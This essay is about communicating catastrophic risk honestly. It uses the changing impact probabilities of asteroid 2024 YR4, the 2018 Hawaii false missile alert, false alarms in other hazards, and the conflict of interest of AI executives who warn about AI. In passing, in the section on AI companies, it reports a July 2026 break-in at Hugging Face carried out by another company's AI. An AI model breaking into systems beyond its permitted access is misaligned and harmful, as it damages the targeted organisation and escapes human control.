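Astronomers make more precise claims. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), by 28 January the estimated chance of an impact in 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which astronomers alert governments, and they sent their first real notification through the United Nations. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. NASA then announced that the asteroid posed no significant threat, in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat to Earth in 2032 and Beyond*. Astronomers have since ruled out a collision with the Moon too (*JWST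 Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

The rise to 3.1% looked like growing danger, but it can happen with an asteroid that is going to miss. Suppose early observations show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a strip a million kilometres wide, which includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so if every path in the strip is equally likely, the chance of an impact is

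12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

Better observations then narrow the strip to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance goes up:

12,700 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 3.2%.

Eventually the strip becomes so narrow that the Earth almost certainly lies outside it, and the chance drops to zero. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for asteroid orbits, had told reporters to expect the chance to rise and then suddenly fall, according to Michigan Public (2025). A briefing on 4 February for the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) also gave the likely outcome (below 0.1%) and the worst case (above 20%).

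Newspapers meanwhile called the asteroid a "city killer" or a potential apocalypse, as Griffin, in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids crashing into Earth*, recalls. Nicky Fox of NASA later presented the episode to Congress as a chance for the world to watch planetary defence at work, according to The Space Review. Whether it raised or lowered public trust is hard to say. Borzych interviewed 36 specialists and went through 900 emails but didn't survey the public. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* suggests that accurate figures weren't always enough for people to understand what was going on. A clearer alert might have said:

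This asteroid has about a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which means a 99% chance of missing. It could destroy a city, but it couldn't end humanity. The chance of a hit may go up over the next few weeks even if the asteroid is going to miss, because we are still narrowing down its path. It will then probably drop to zero.

Of 100 asteroids that each have a 3% chance of hitting Earth, about 97 should miss. People who hear this along with a warning have less reason to feel misled if the asteroid misses.

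An outright mistake, however, may lead some people to doubt the next warning. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,880 tweets from before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Mistrust of authority emerged as a theme only after the correction, when people asked how they could believe the next alert. The paper doesn't report how common this reaction was, and its data end after 76 minutes, so the mistrust may have been brief.

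Studies of other hazards suggest that repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond, according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss*. But failing to warn can be worse than a false alarm. In the 1970s, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. The disaster they feared never came, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. The failure to warn people before the Nevado del Ruiz eruption in Colombia drew lasting criticism. The paper also cites evidence that forecasters can keep their credibility after an imperfect forecast if they are open about uncertainty.

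Even a successful warning can look like a false alarm. When health officials act in time to prevent an outbreak, people may decide there was never any danger, according to *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning Systems for Vector‐Borne Diseases*. Campaigners against nuclear war or dangerous AI would face the same reaction if they succeeded. They can reduce the problem by making smaller predictions with dates, such as what AI agents will be able to do by the end of next year, and by admitting when they are wrong.

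### When the people warning also build AI

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, listeners can take it as an admission or as a boast. The warning seems honest because few companies call their own products deadly. But it also implies that the company's product is very powerful, which makes it sound like a good investment.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and all this distracts from the harm AI does today. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. AI companies also talk about present harms, which can damage their brands. But the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from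 those harms.

Some of the warnings are also older than the products. Joy wrote about dangerous machines in 2000 and Nick Bostrom in 2002, long before anyone could invest in OpenAI. Companies can still use those warnings now, and critics cited in *WHO and artificial intelligence* argue that dramatic stories about AI hide political motives. They may be right, but a warning can serve someone's political or financial interests and still be true.

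The suspicion still matters if it stops people from listening. In dial tests by Engagious, warnings from three company heads convinced some liberals but not conservatives, while an account of the Hugging Face incident did better with both. In one of Kahan's nanotechnology experiments, people tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values. Neither result identifies a messenger everyone would believe. A better test would give separate groups the same paragraph, attributed to a different source for each group (a company head, a former employee, an academic with no stake in the industry or a retired general), and ask how far they believed it.

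Until someone runs that test, a speaker can bring up the conflict of interest before the audience does:

The heads of several AI companies say that AI could be catastrophic. They may well mean it, but they also make money when people think AI is powerful. Some evidence, though, didn't start with them. In July 2026, a company called Hugging Face reported a break-in before anyone knew that another company's AI had done it.

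Campaign groups should be equally open about themselves, since many of them raise money by warning people.

### Informing and persuading

Informing people means helping them understand a risk well enough to judge it, and it can succeed even if they remain unworried. Persuading them means seeking a particular result, such as a signature or a donation. Persuasion isn't wrong in itself, and a doctor who explains a vaccine and then recommends it both informs and persuades. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it depends on hiding something that would matter to the listener. A speaker can check for this by asking whether the message would still work if the audience knew why she had chosen it. A campaigner who gives only the risk per century, because the yearly figure sounds too small, would fail this check but could pass it by giving both figures.

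Officials sometimes hide information because they are afraid of causing panic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* treats "mass panic" as a myth that has persisted despite the evidence against it. After the false alert in Hawaii, one complaint was that people hadn't known how to take shelter. They needed more information, and fear of panic would have been a poor reason to withhold it.

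People also deserve to know that a precaution may turn out to be unnecessary. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* discusses people who had to isolate after a positive coronavirus test, even though some of them might not have been infected. It recommends telling them this, to respect their right to make up their own minds and to prepare them for being asked to isolate again. Similarly, a campaigner seeking public money for pandemic defences could say that a pandemic may never come but the defences are still worth having.

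Listeners need to know what experts disagree about, not only that they disagree, which is true of most subjects. Experts on nuclear winter disagree largely about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Disagreements about AI include whether people will lose control of it at all, and the experts in the German survey thought this less likely than the public did. A speaker convinced of the danger can explain why she thinks those experts are wrong, but she shouldn't leave out their view.

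*From Catastrophic to Concrete* advises mobilising people over jobs and children, which is a harder case. The harms to both are real, and a campaigner who cares about them can honestly begin there. But if the campaign's main purpose is to get rules that would prevent a catastrophe, supporters ought to know that before they sign anything. The campaigner could say, "These rules would help protect your job, but our main reason for wanting them is that we think AI could cause a catastrophe." Some people might then decide not to sign, which is their right.
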